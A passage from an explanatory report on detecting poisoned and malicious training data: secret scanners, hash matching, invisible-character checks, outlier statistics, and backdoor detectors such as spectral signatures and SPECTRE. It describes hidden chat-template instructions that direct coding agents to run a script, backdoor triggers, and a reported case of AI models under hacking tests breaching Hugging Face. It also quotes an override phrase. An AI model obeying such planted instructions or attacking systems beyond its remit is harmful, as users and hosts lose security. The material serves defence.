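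The ban on scripts also did not cover everything that ran on Hugging Face's own servers. In July 2026, a malicious dataset exploited a loader there that still ran outside code and a flaw in the handling of configuration files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder stole credentials and reached some internal datasets, but that the company found no tampering with public ones. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the attack came from OpenAI models that were being tested on their hacking ability. Hugging Face has closed both routes. It detected the break-in by monitoring its servers for unusual activity, after the dataset's code had already run.

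### Passwords and access keys

Programmers often write passwords and access keys directly into code that anyone can read. A model trained on that code may repeat them. Someone who finds a key to a curator's account could also use it to replace a trusted dataset with a poisoned one.

Many services issue keys in a recognisable format, such as a fixed prefix followed by a set number of letters and digits. A scanner searches for these patterns, but most matches may be harmless. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes SecretBench, a collection that came from running 761 patterns over 818 public code repositories. The patterns matched 97,479 strings, and reviewers checking by hand judged 15,084 of them (about 15%) to be real secrets. The others included dummy passwords and placeholders.

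A scanner can avoid most of these false alarms by trying each key on the service that issued it. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, did this for the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, using 20 servers to run the scanner TruffleHog on 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion web pages. The scan found 11,908 keys and passwords that still worked, on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. Many keys appeared on more than one page, and one appeared 57,029 times. Despite the title, the scan did not cover DeepSeek's private training data, and Leon did not test whether any model had learned the keys.

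Testing keys can still miss real secrets. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* warns that a key can fail the test because the service is temporarily offline. A password for a company's private database may have no public service to test it on. A curator who wants to keep secrets out of a model can therefore replace every likely key with a placeholder, though this also alters some harmless text.

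Deleting a key from a dataset does not make it safe, because the original page is still online. Only the key's owner or the service that issued it can cancel it. Leon considered it impractical to write to some 12,000 website owners and instead worked with the most affected services, which cancelled several thousand keys. When Hugging Face finds a working key in a repository, it emails the owner, who may do nothing. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found 2,934 different keys on the site, in the code of apps rather than in datasets. The paper attributes them to gaps in detection, but owners may have ignored warnings about some of them.

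### Known abuse images

A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies of a known abuse image, so curators search for edited copies with perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures similar codes. One simple version, the *difference hash*, works as follows:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid nine cells wide and eight cells high, and convert it to shades of grey.
2. In each row, compare each cell with the one to its right. Write 1 if the left cell is brighter and 0 if it is not.
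3. Join the eight digits from each of the eight rows into a 64-digit code.

Saving the picture at lower quality changes the brightness of each cell only slightly, so few digits of its code change. A program compares two pictures by counting the positions where their codes differ, and it reports a match if the count is within a chosen limit.

A higher limit catches more edited copies but causes more false matches. If the digits were random, two unrelated hashes would differ in 10 or fewer places about once in 100 million comparisons. Checking 5 billion pictures against a list of a million hashes takes 5 quadrillion comparisons, so it would produce about 50 million false matches. Longer hashes make such chance matches much rarer. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook released in 2019, has 256 digits, and random hashes of that length would almost never match at its usual limit of 31 differences.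 The remaining false matches tend to involve pictures with little detail, such as plain backgrounds.

The lists come from organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts examine reported images. The organisations share hashes with approved partners, so a curator can search for the images without keeping copies of them. The curator removes each match and reports it to the authorities. Researchers found some of the abuse images in LAION-5B by matching hashes.

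Mirroring or heavily cropping an image can change its perceptual hash enough to prevent a match, and a newly made image is not on any list of known hashes.

### Invisible characters and hidden instructions

Some text characters are invisible. One set of these, the *tag characters*, includes a copy of every English letter. An attacker can use them to write sentences that a reader can't see but a language model can process. An invisible character could also trigger a backdoor, and a person reviewing the poisoned records would not notice it.

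A scanner checks each character against a list of invisible characters and reports where they appear. Deleting them all would damage legitimate text. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters from joining, many emoji use another to combine several symbols into one, and the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain invisible tag characters. A more precise rule permits these uses and flags long runs of invisible characters anywhere else.

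Web pages can also hide ordinary words, such as white text on a white background. Curators have to check the original page for this, because text extraction removes the colours but may keep the words. Searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" finds copied attacks but misses reworded ones, and it also flags security articles that quote the phrase. Distinguishing attacks from articles about them requires software that can analyse meaning.

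In November 2026, a security project called malspark found instructions hidden in the *chat templates* of model packages. A chat template is text that software adds around each message a user sends to a model. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had 2,428 downloads in total. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the templates in three of them told AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". The other two carried a Windows remote-control program after the model's parameters, and their templates made the model start each reply with a command to run it. One of these files held the program in compressed form, which changes the bytes that a malware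 signature would match.

### Threats missing from the catalogue

Attackers can change malware faster than defenders can update their lists of known bad files. In late 2025, criminals used a dataset repository on Hugging Face to store an Android app that spied on its users. *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery*, by the security company Bitdefender, found that they uploaded a new version about every 15 minutes and that the repository had recorded more than 6,000 changes in about 29 days. Each version did the same thing but had a different cryptographic hash, so it didn't match any earlier version on a list. Bitdefender could still recognise the app by its behaviour and the permissions it requested. Hugging Face took the datasets down after Bitdefender reported them.

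High scores on known attacks are weak evidence that a scanner will catch new ones. The scanner in *DITTO* detected all 92 malicious models in a test, but its developers built the test from attacks that they or other researchers had already described. One of these attacks, which the developers discovered themselves, changes the table of shortcuts that a pickle file can use in place of function names. Existing scanners did not track those changes.

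Poisoned text is even harder to catalogue because it doesn't have to contain malware, keys or invisible characters. A scanner could find the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments by searching for their trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, but only because the researchers published it. An attacker would choose a different trigger and keep it secret.

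## Finding outliers with statistics

Unlike scanners, statistical methods don't require the curator to know an attacker's trigger. A program describes each record with numbers, such as its length or how often it uses each word, and computes an *outlier score*, which measures how far the record is from most of the data. The curator sets a threshold and reviews or deletes every record that scores above it. There are many ways to define "far", and each depends on an assumption about how bad records differ from good ones.

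### Distance from the mean

The simplest score uses one measurement. The *z-score* is the number of standard deviations between a value and the mean:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A common rule flags any value more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. If the clean values follow a bell curve, the rule wrongly flags about one in 370 of them, or some 700,000 documents in a dataset of 260 million. It also relies on the bad values being too few to affect the mean and standard deviation. If there are more, they can distort both enough to go unflagged, which statisticians call *masking*.

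Suppose the clean values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every poisoned value is 10. If a share p of all the values is poisoned, the overall mean is 10p, and the score of a poisoned value is

z = √(100(1 − p) / (1 + 100p))

At 5% poison, the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 2.4. The poisoned values then lie 4.0 standard deviations from the mean, and the rule catches them. At 20% poison, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4.1, so the same values lie only 2.0 standard deviations away and pass. Larger poisoned values would not be easier to catch, because they would also increase the standard deviation. Their score stays below √((1 − p)/p) however large they are, where p is the poisoned fraction. This limit is 3 when p is 10%.

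*Robust statistics* reduces the problem by using estimates that a minority of bad values cannot move far. The median replaces the mean, and the *median absolute deviation* (MAD) replaces the standard deviation. The MAD is the median distance of the values from their own median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation on bell-curve data.

| Share of values poisoned | Score from mean and standard deviation | Score from median and MAD |
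|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 3.1 |

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example of five length measurements, one of which was entered as 63.1 instead of 6.31. The z-score of the wrong value is only 1.79, the highest possible in a set of five. Its robust score, which is based on the median instead of the mean, is above 1,200. The median is less affected by outliers, but it is a less precise estimate than the mean when the data is clean.

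Masking matters most when bad records make up several percent of the data. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would barely move the mean of a web-scale dataset, so they would cause little masking. But a z-score could find them only if they were extreme on a feature the curator measured.

### Several measurements at once

A record can be ordinary in every measurement and still be an odd combination. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes this into account:

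D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the record's list of measurements, μ is the list of their means, and Σ is the *covariance matrix*, a table of how much each measurement varies and how closely each pair varies together. For example, long documents usually contain more distinct words than short ones. Suppose the correlation between length and number of distinct words is 0.9. A document 2 standard deviations above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. A document 2 standard deviations above average in length and 2 below in distinct words, perhaps because it repeats a paragraph, has a Mahalanobis distance of 8.9, although both documents are the same straight-line distance from the mean, 2.8.

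The formula assumes that the clean records form a single, roughly elliptical cloud, and outliers can go undetected if they stretch the fitted ellipse. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the body and brain weights of 28 animal species, including three dinosaurs with large bodies and small brains. The dinosaurs stretch the ellipse so much that they fall near its edge. A robust method, the *minimum covariance determinant*, searches for the most compact group containing at least half the records and computes μ and Σ from that group alone. The dinosaurs lie far outside the ellipse these estimates produce.

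Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, compared the two distances on 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. The ordinary distance flagged none of the wines, while the robust distance showed seven clear outliers. For the robust distance, however, they recommend having at least five times as many records as measurements. Rousseeuw and Hubert advise using other methods when each record has more than about 20 measurements, and a text dataset with one measurement for each distinct word has tens of thousands.

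With that many measurements, a record's distance from the mean is a poor way to tell whether it is bad, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. If a record has d independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, the small deviations add up, and a typical clean record lies about √d from the mean. With 10,000 measurements, that distance is 100. Suppose 1% of the records are bad and all lie 100 from the mean in the same direction. None is farther out than a typical clean record, but together they move the mean by 1. Taking the median of each measurement separately can produce an error of about the same size.

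The method they describe, *filtering*, looks for the direction in which the records vary most. In this example, the clean records have a variance of 1 in every direction, but the bad records raise the variance in their direction to about 100. A program removes the records that are most extreme in that direction and repeats the search until no direction has an abnormal variance. This also removes some good records. Bad records scattered in random directions may be impossible to identify, but they largely cancel out and do little harm to the mean. In the tests reported in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the error of earlier methods grew with the number of measurements, while filtering's error stayed close to the error from random sampling alone.

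Filtering protects averages, but a backdoor can cause harm without shifting an average. If 250 poisoned documents out of 260 million lay in the same direction, they would raise the variance in that direction by only about 1%. Poison may stand out more in a trained model's representations, and other detectors apply the same idea to those.

### Neighbours and random cuts

Some datasets form several clusters, for instance one for each language. A *nearest-neighbour score* can handle these because it uses only the average distance from a record to the k records closest to it. The score assumes that bad records are isolated, so if more than k bad records resemble one another, they count as each other's neighbours and look normal. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* that to catch such a group, k must be much larger than the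 group and much smaller than the number of normal records. A curator doesn't know how many bad records there are, and a large k also makes small groups of good records look isolated.

An *isolation forest* doesn't need a k. The program picks a random measurement and a random cutting point between its lowest and highest values, then divides the records in two at that point. It keeps dividing the groups until every record is alone. It repeats the whole process many times and averages the number of cuts it took to isolate each record. Outliers should take fewer cuts than other records. With the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the first cut has a 70% chance of falling between 3 and 10, which isolates the 10. A formula that Zheng and colleagues derived for data with one measurement gives an average of 1.3 cuts for the 10 and between 2.5 and 3.4 for the others.

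The program converts the average number of cuts h into a score:

s = 2^(−h/c)

The constant c is the typical number of cuts for a sample of that size, which is 2.57 for five values. The value 10 scores 0.70, and the value 2 scores 0.40.

Groups of bad records are also a problem for isolation forests. Zheng and colleagues found that the gap needed to expose a group at the edge of the data grows with the square of the group's size, so a group twice as large has to lie four times as far away. The forest is also less sensitive to outliers between two clouds of data than to those at the edge. Building each set of cuts from a small random sample makes groups easier to detect, because few members of a group land in the same sample. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) uses the same sampling to reduce masking in a detector based on distances. On a standard collection of tests, the detector was about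 as accurate as an isolation forest, but its scores varied less between runs.

### Unusual words

For text, a curator can compare each document with a *reference dataset*, a large body of writing that the curator trusts. A program looks up the share q(w) of the reference that each word w makes up and averages over the document's N words:

surprise = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(w)

Rare words add much more to the total than common words. Ordinary English averages roughly 10 bits per word. Tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 average at least 16.6 bits, so the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would stand out, but the plain prose that Hu and colleagues found most effective probably would not. The score also ignores word order, so "Citroën makes better cars than Renault" and "Renault makes better cars than Citroën" get the same score.

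The program can also list the words that are much more common in the whole dataset than in the reference. A made-up trigger in 250 documents would be on that list, but so would the names of new products, politicians and football players. The comparison assumes that the reference is clean and covers the same subjects and period.

More elaborate detectors have also struggled with poison that resembles ordinary data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added 100 poisoned records to 5,040 clean ones in a set of mathematics questions and answers. The poison was meant to make a model reveal questions that other people had contributed. They tried three text anomaly detectors on the instructions, the responses, and both together, and flagged the 2% of records with the highest scores. Five of the nine combinations found no poison. The best caught 39% of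 it, far more than random flagging would, and 37% of the records it flagged were poisoned.

### Records that are too similar

Attackers often reuse their material, as the people who sent VirusTotal many variants of one ransomware family did. The copies may not be outliers, since each has the others as neighbours, but a program can look for the similarity itself. *MinHash* does this for text:

1. Break each document into overlapping runs of five words.
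2. Define the similarity J of two documents as the number of runs they share, divided by the number that appear in either.
3. Turn each run into a number with a hash function, and keep only the smallest number from each document. Any run in either document is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, so the chance that both documents have the same smallest number is J.
4. Repeat with 128 different hash functions. The share of matches estimates J, typically to within about 0.04.

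Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word document alters five of its 496 five-word runs, so the two versions have a Jaccard similarity (J) of 0.98. Their cryptographic hashes would be completely different.

A dataset of 260 million documents contains about 34 quadrillion pairs, too many to compare. The program therefore divides each document's 128 numbers into 16 groups of eight and compares two documents only if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The chance of such a match is 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶, which is 95% when J is 0.8 and 6% when J is 0.5.

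According to the NSA guidance, duplicates can skew a model and make it worse at handling new cases, so curators have reason to remove them even without an attacker. Keeping one document from each group of near-copies would reduce 250 near-copies to one. It would also remove extra copies of licences, recipes and news agency stories, usually with little loss. But MinHash cannot find poison that makes the same point in different words, and it would miss Souly and colleagues' documents, which shared a trigger but had different openings and different random tokens.

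### A limit on the damage

Testing a filter against known attacks does not show how well it will work against new ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculated a limit on the harm any attack could do. They assume that a defender removes outliers and then trains a classifier on the remaining data. The attacker knows the clean data and the defender's method, and can add a number of poisoned records equal to a fraction ε of the number of clean ones.

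Training tries to minimise the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. For a filter that the poison cannot influence, the worst loss on new data is at most approximately

min over models θ of [average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × largest loss of θ on any record the filter accepts]

The limit holds because training chooses the model with the lowest total loss. For any model θ, the expression in brackets is at least as large as the model's total loss on the clean data and any poison that gets through, so the trained model's total loss cannot exceed the expression's lowest value. Its loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed that value either, because a loss is never negative.

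The guarantee requires that the loss on new data be close to the loss on the clean training data, and that the filter not remove clean records that matter much to the model. The loss must also be *convex*, which means that training cannot get stuck on a solution that is worse than the best one. The loss is convex for the simple classifiers in the paper but not for language models. Computing the limit requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare filters at the design stage, not to certify a deployed system.

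"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" tested a filter that removes records far from the centre of their class. The filter worked well on two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack tested pushed the error above 4%, and the certified limits on the error were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, poison equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film, so there are many ways for a harmful record to stay close to the centre of its class.

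Those results assumed that the filter had the true centre of each class. A real curator has to estimate the centres from data that may be poisoned, so masking becomes a problem again. With estimated centres and poison at 30%, the error reached 40% on the handwritten digits and 22% on dogs and fish. At 5% or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image datasets were safe. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later found in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) that coordinated poison can pass a broad range of such filters.

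The guarantee also covers only average error. A backdoor that leaves nearly all ordinary predictions unchanged could satisfy it.

### Rare but valid records

An outlier filter deletes a larger share of small groups than of large ones. Suppose 1% of a dataset is written in a minority dialect. The outlier scores of the other records follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The dialect's scores have the same spread but a mean of 2, because its spellings are rare in the rest of the data. A filter that deletes the highest-scoring 2% of all records would then delete about 44% of the dialect and 1.6% of everything else. A curator who looked only at the overall deletion rate would miss this loss.

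Robust methods can make this worse, because they fit the majority more closely. The dinosaurs in Rousseeuw and Hubert's example were correct measurements of real animals, and the robust distance worked as intended when it flagged them. Rousseeuw and Hubert advise investigating why outliers are unusual rather than simply deleting them. Investigating each outlier is easy in a dataset of 28 species, but nobody can do it for millions of documents.

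Before applying the filter, a curator can instead measure how much it would delete from each language, dialect or subject. Scoring each record only against others from its own group would spare most of the dialect. However, this requires a reliable way to identify the group, and estimates of what is normal are less certain for a small group. Fewer poisoned records are also needed to distort a small group's estimate.

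### Comparing new data with old

Many systems receive new data every day or month, and an operator can compare each batch with earlier ones. One standard method, the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, compares two batches on a single measurement, such as document length. For every possible length, a program calculates the share of documents in each batch that are no longer than that. The test result is the largest difference between the two shares at any length. With 10,000 documents in each batch, chance alone produces a difference above 0.019 only about 5% of the time.

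If poison makes up a share p of a new batch and nothing else has changed, it can alter the true difference by at most p. Poison at 0.1% would be too small to distinguish from the random variation between batches of 10,000. Larger batches reduce that variation, but they also make the test detect many small, harmless changes.

Data often changes harmlessly through *data drift*, in which the data coming into a system gradually stops resembling the data it was trained on. According to the NSA guidance, slow changes in a system's accuracy and performance are more likely to come from drift, while abrupt, dramatic changes are more likely to come from poisoning, because attackers often want quick and large effects.

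Some cases fit the guidance, such as the attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay. But the guidance's own examples of drift include a switch from miles to kilometres, which would multiply every distance by 1.6 at once, and a company merger, which could change who accesses which files within days. A new kind of malware can also appear suddenly. Conversely, a steady supply of articles like the Pravda network's need not cause a sudden change in anyone's data, and a backdoor may not change ordinary accuracy at all.

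Even if attacks are usually abrupt, most abrupt changes may still be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one change in 100 is an attack, and that 80% of attacks but only 20% of harmless changes are abrupt. Out of 10,000 changes, 80 would be abrupt attacks and 1,980 would be abrupt but harmless, so an abrupt change would have about a 4% chance of being an attack, compared with about 0.25% for a gradual change. It would then make sense to investigate abrupt changes first, but an operator who treated every one as an attack would usually be wrong.

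Operators can detect slow attacks by comparing new data with a fixed batch they trust. Suppose the share of poison rises by half a percentage point each month and a test raises an alarm at a difference of 2 points. The test would never raise an alarm if it compared each month with the one before, but it would after about four months if it compared each month with the fixed batch. Ordinary drift also builds up against a fixed batch, so the alarm would not show whether poison or drift caused the difference.

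The records behind the change are usually more informative than its speed. A switch in units affects every record that passes through the same software, and the engineers' change log should show when it happened. If the change comes from a new group of similar records, the operator can look up who supplied them and when.

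## Finding poisoned records in a model's internal representations

A trigger that changes one pixel barely affects the statistics of a photograph, but a network trained on that photograph may respond to the pixel more strongly than to anything else in the picture. Some detectors therefore train a model on the suspect data and look for outliers among its *representations*, the lists of numbers the model uses to encode each record.

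### Why training makes a trigger stand out

A neural network processes a picture in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list, and the final layer turns the last list into a label. Early layers tend to detect simple features such as edges, while later ones tend to detect whatever features help to choose the label.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, stores each picture as 3,072 numbers, and a one-pixel trigger changes three of them. Suppose an attacker adds this pixel to pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". To fit these records, the network must give the pixel enough weight to override the truck's features. In the later layers, the pixel may therefore account for much of the difference between a poisoned truck and a real deer.

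*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) discusses two explanations. The trigger's signal may overwhelm the other signals, or the network may learn the trigger as a shortcut that has little to do with how it recognises deer. Either way, poisoned and clean records with the same label should form separate groups. Qi and colleagues call this expectation the *latent separability assumption*, and all three methods below depend on it.

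Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, compared clustering raw data with clustering a model's internal representations of it. They used images of handwritten digits, 10% of which were poisoned. Clustering the pixels correctly sorted only 58.6% of the images into poisoned and clean, while calling every image clean would have been right about 90% of the time. Clustering the representations of the same images was almost 100% accurate.

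A developer has to train a trial model on the suspect data, remove the records that the detector flags, and train again. This takes little compute for a small image classifier, but for a large language model the trial run could take as much as the final one. A smaller trial model would take less compute but might not learn the same backdoor.

In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) avoid the trial run by training ordinary classifiers to recognise poisoned pictures from the representations of ImageBind, a ready-made model. They tested this on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack. However, ImageBind has not learned the attacker's trigger, so there is no reason to expect its representations to amplify the trigger. The classifiers also need examples of poisoned pictures to learn from, and the design handles new kinds of attack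 by adding detectors.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method divides the records under each label into two groups and checks whether one of them looks like poison:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training record through the network and save the numbers from the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Group the records by label.
4. Compress each record's list to 10 numbers, because distances are less informative when there are very many numbers.
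5. Split each group into two clusters with *k-means*. The program picks two centres, assigns each record to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until the clusters settle.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. The most reliable was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the records in that cluster. The new network's prediction usually matches a clean record's label, but a stop sign mislabelled as a speed limit is classified as a stop sign. The score is the number of records whose predictions match their labels, divided by the number assigned the most common other label. A score below 1 indicates poison. Across ten classes, poisoned clusters scored 0.13 or less and clean ones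 at least 3.5. The drawback is that the test requires an additional training run.

A test that needs less computation compares the sizes of the two clusters. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, while a class with 15% poison split 15 to 85. But one clean class split 30 to 70 and a class with 30% poison split 29 to 71, so these two classes could not be told apart by size alone. The remaining test, the *silhouette score*, measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was at most 0.11 for clean classes and usually higher for poisoned ones, though two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.

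The clustering separated poisoned from clean records almost perfectly on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews when at least 10% of a class was poisoned. In the film reviews, the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of positive reviews labelled "negative". The smaller cluster held 479 reviews, and its most typical words included the signature as well as "good" and "fun". A person who saw those words in reviews labelled "negative" would have good reason to suspect an attack.

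The method also worked when a single class contained different kinds of images. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, the method still separated the poisoned images with about 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that the network did not need to learn the differences among digits that shared a label, but did have to distinguish that class from the one the poisoned images came from.

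Later tests were less favourable. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that a threshold low enough to detect more than half of the poisoned classes also flagged about half of the clean ones. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) applies the method to medical images and adds a safeguard, because the method otherwise reports a suspicious minority cluster in every clean class. The safeguard reduces these false alarms but does not eliminate them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the representations of poisoned and clean records separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

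### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction instead of two clusters. They borrow from robust statistics the idea that a group of bad records raises the variance in the direction where it lies. Their procedure is:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representations R(x) of its n records from one of the later layers.
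3. Subtract their average, R̄, from each representation, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
4. Compute the matrix's *top right singular vector*, v. This is the direction, of length 1, in which the centred representations vary most.
5. Give each record an outlier score, the square of its distance from the average along that direction:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

6. Remove the highest-scoring records under each label, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned records the defender expects.
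7. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The extra half is a safety margin to catch poisoned records whose scores are not quite the highest. The defender also loses clean data, because they do not know which label the attacker chose and remove the same number of records from every label. CIFAR-10 has ten labels with 5,000 training pictures each. A defender who expects 250 poisoned pictures removes 375 from every label, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is 7% of the training set.

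Tran and colleagues tested eight main combinations of trigger and labels on CIFAR-10, using small marks as triggers. With 500 poisoned pictures, equal to 10% of the clean pictures under the target label, the procedure left zero to seven in the data. With 250, it left none in four cases and 7, 10, 24 and 57 in the others. Before the removal, the networks misclassified 74% to almost 100% of pictures with the trigger. After retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, even when 57 poisoned pictures remained, presumably because these were too few to install the backdoor.

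Simpler measures on the same representations did not work as well. The magnitudes of the representation vectors overlapped substantially between clean and poisoned pictures, and projecting the vectors onto a random direction was not enough to separate the two groups. The procedure also failed on raw pixels.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues proved that their method works if the clean and poisoned groups are far enough apart:

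‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The left side is the squared distance between the two groups' means. On the right, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the fraction of the label's records that are poisoned, which must be below one half. If the condition holds, there is a threshold along the direction v such that less than a fraction ε of the clean records lie beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned records lie short of it.

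Taking square roots gives the required gap in standard deviations, √(6/ε):

| Poisoned share of the label | Gap that guarantees separation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 |
| 5% | 11 |
| 1% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 77 |

The required gap grows as the poisoned share shrinks for two reasons. Poison adds ε(1 − ε) times the squared gap to the variance along the line between the means, so a small group has to lie far away to determine the direction of greatest variance. A small group also needs a stricter threshold, because otherwise the clean records beyond the threshold could outnumber the poisoned ones. The proof sets the threshold with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, including those where extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve.

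The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It requires a gap of about 8 standard deviations, but the statistics that Tran and colleagues published for two of their attacks imply gaps of only about 4 and 5.6. The procedure still left only seven poisoned pictures out of 500 in one case and none in the other.

A less demanding calculation shows the same trend. Suppose the clean records barely vary in the poison's direction but have a standard deviation of σ in another. The poison's direction has the greatest variance only if ε(1 − ε) times the squared gap exceeds σ². That requires a gap of 3.3 standard deviations at 10% poison but 32 at 0.1%. A method that checks only the direction of greatest variance will therefore probably miss very small amounts of poison unless the trigger's signal is very strong.

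This matters for large text datasets, where 250 poisoned documents can be enough for an attack to work. If 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned, the guarantee requires a gap of about 2,500 standard deviations. Pretraining text also has no labels to divide it by, but a curator could divide it by subject or source. This would help if most of the poisoned documents fell into one group. For example, 250 poisoned documents would make up 5% of a group of 5,000, but the curator would have to choose the right grouping without knowing what the attacker had done.

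### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses poison that lies in a direction with little variance. It rescales the representations so that the clean records vary equally in every direction, a step called *whitening*.

Suppose the clean records have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Poisoned records make up 5% of the data and lie 6 units from the clean mean in the second direction, which raises the variance there to about 2.7. Spectral signatures would miss the poison because the method uses the direction with the highest variance, which is the first. After whitening, the clean records have a variance of 1 in both directions, so the second direction, at about 2.7, has the highest variance.

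Whitening has to use the variance of the clean records alone. If the program used all the records, it would rescale the 2.7 to 1 as well and hide the poison. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which filtering without whitening, or after whitening with an ordinary estimate of the variance, does not reduce the share of poison at all. SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean mean and covariance with robust statistics. Its full procedure is:

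1. Train a network on the suspect data and collect the representations under each label.
2. Compress each representation to a smaller number of dimensions, k. Robust estimation needs a number of records that grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 clean pictures per label for representations of 4,096 numbers.
3. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean records robustly.
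4. Whiten each compressed representation h: h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
5. Score each record by how far it lies from the centre, giving more weight to directions in which the variance is still unusually high.
6. Remove the highest-scoring records, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

The score in step 5 comes from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), which developed it because a single direction can miss outliers that lie in several. Its formula is

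τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened records, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. With α = 0, the score weights all directions equally. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction of greatest variance alone. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In one test with 500 poisoned pictures, weighting all directions equally left three of them in the data, using only the direction of greatest variance left 118, and α = 4 left none.

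The defender does not know k or which label the attacker chose. SPECTRE tries different values of k for every label and picks the pair with the highest average score after whitening. It identified the attacker's label in every experiment where the backdoor worked on more than a third of test pictures.

Hayase and colleagues compared all three methods on CIFAR-10 truck images that had a one-pixel trigger and were labeled "deer". To test activation clustering under the most favorable conditions, they specified which of its two clusters contained more poison.

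| Poisoned pictures planted | Backdoor success with no defence | Found by activation clustering | Found by spectral signatures | Found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 375 | 471 | 500 |
| 250 | 89% | 54 | 103 | 249 |
| 125 | 63% | 11 | 0 | 122 |

With 125 poisoned pictures, spectral signatures removed only clean ones, and the backdoor's success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining. When only 15 pictures were poisoned, SPECTRE found none of them, but they had almost no effect on the network. The dangerous range for a detector is where there are enough poisoned records to install a backdoor but too few for the detector to find. In this test, that range was wide for spectral signatures and nearly absent for SPECTRE.

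SPECTRE also found poisoned pictures that had correct labels. In three clean-label attacks with 125 poisoned pictures each, it found all 125 every time, while spectral signatures found 1, 0 and 28.

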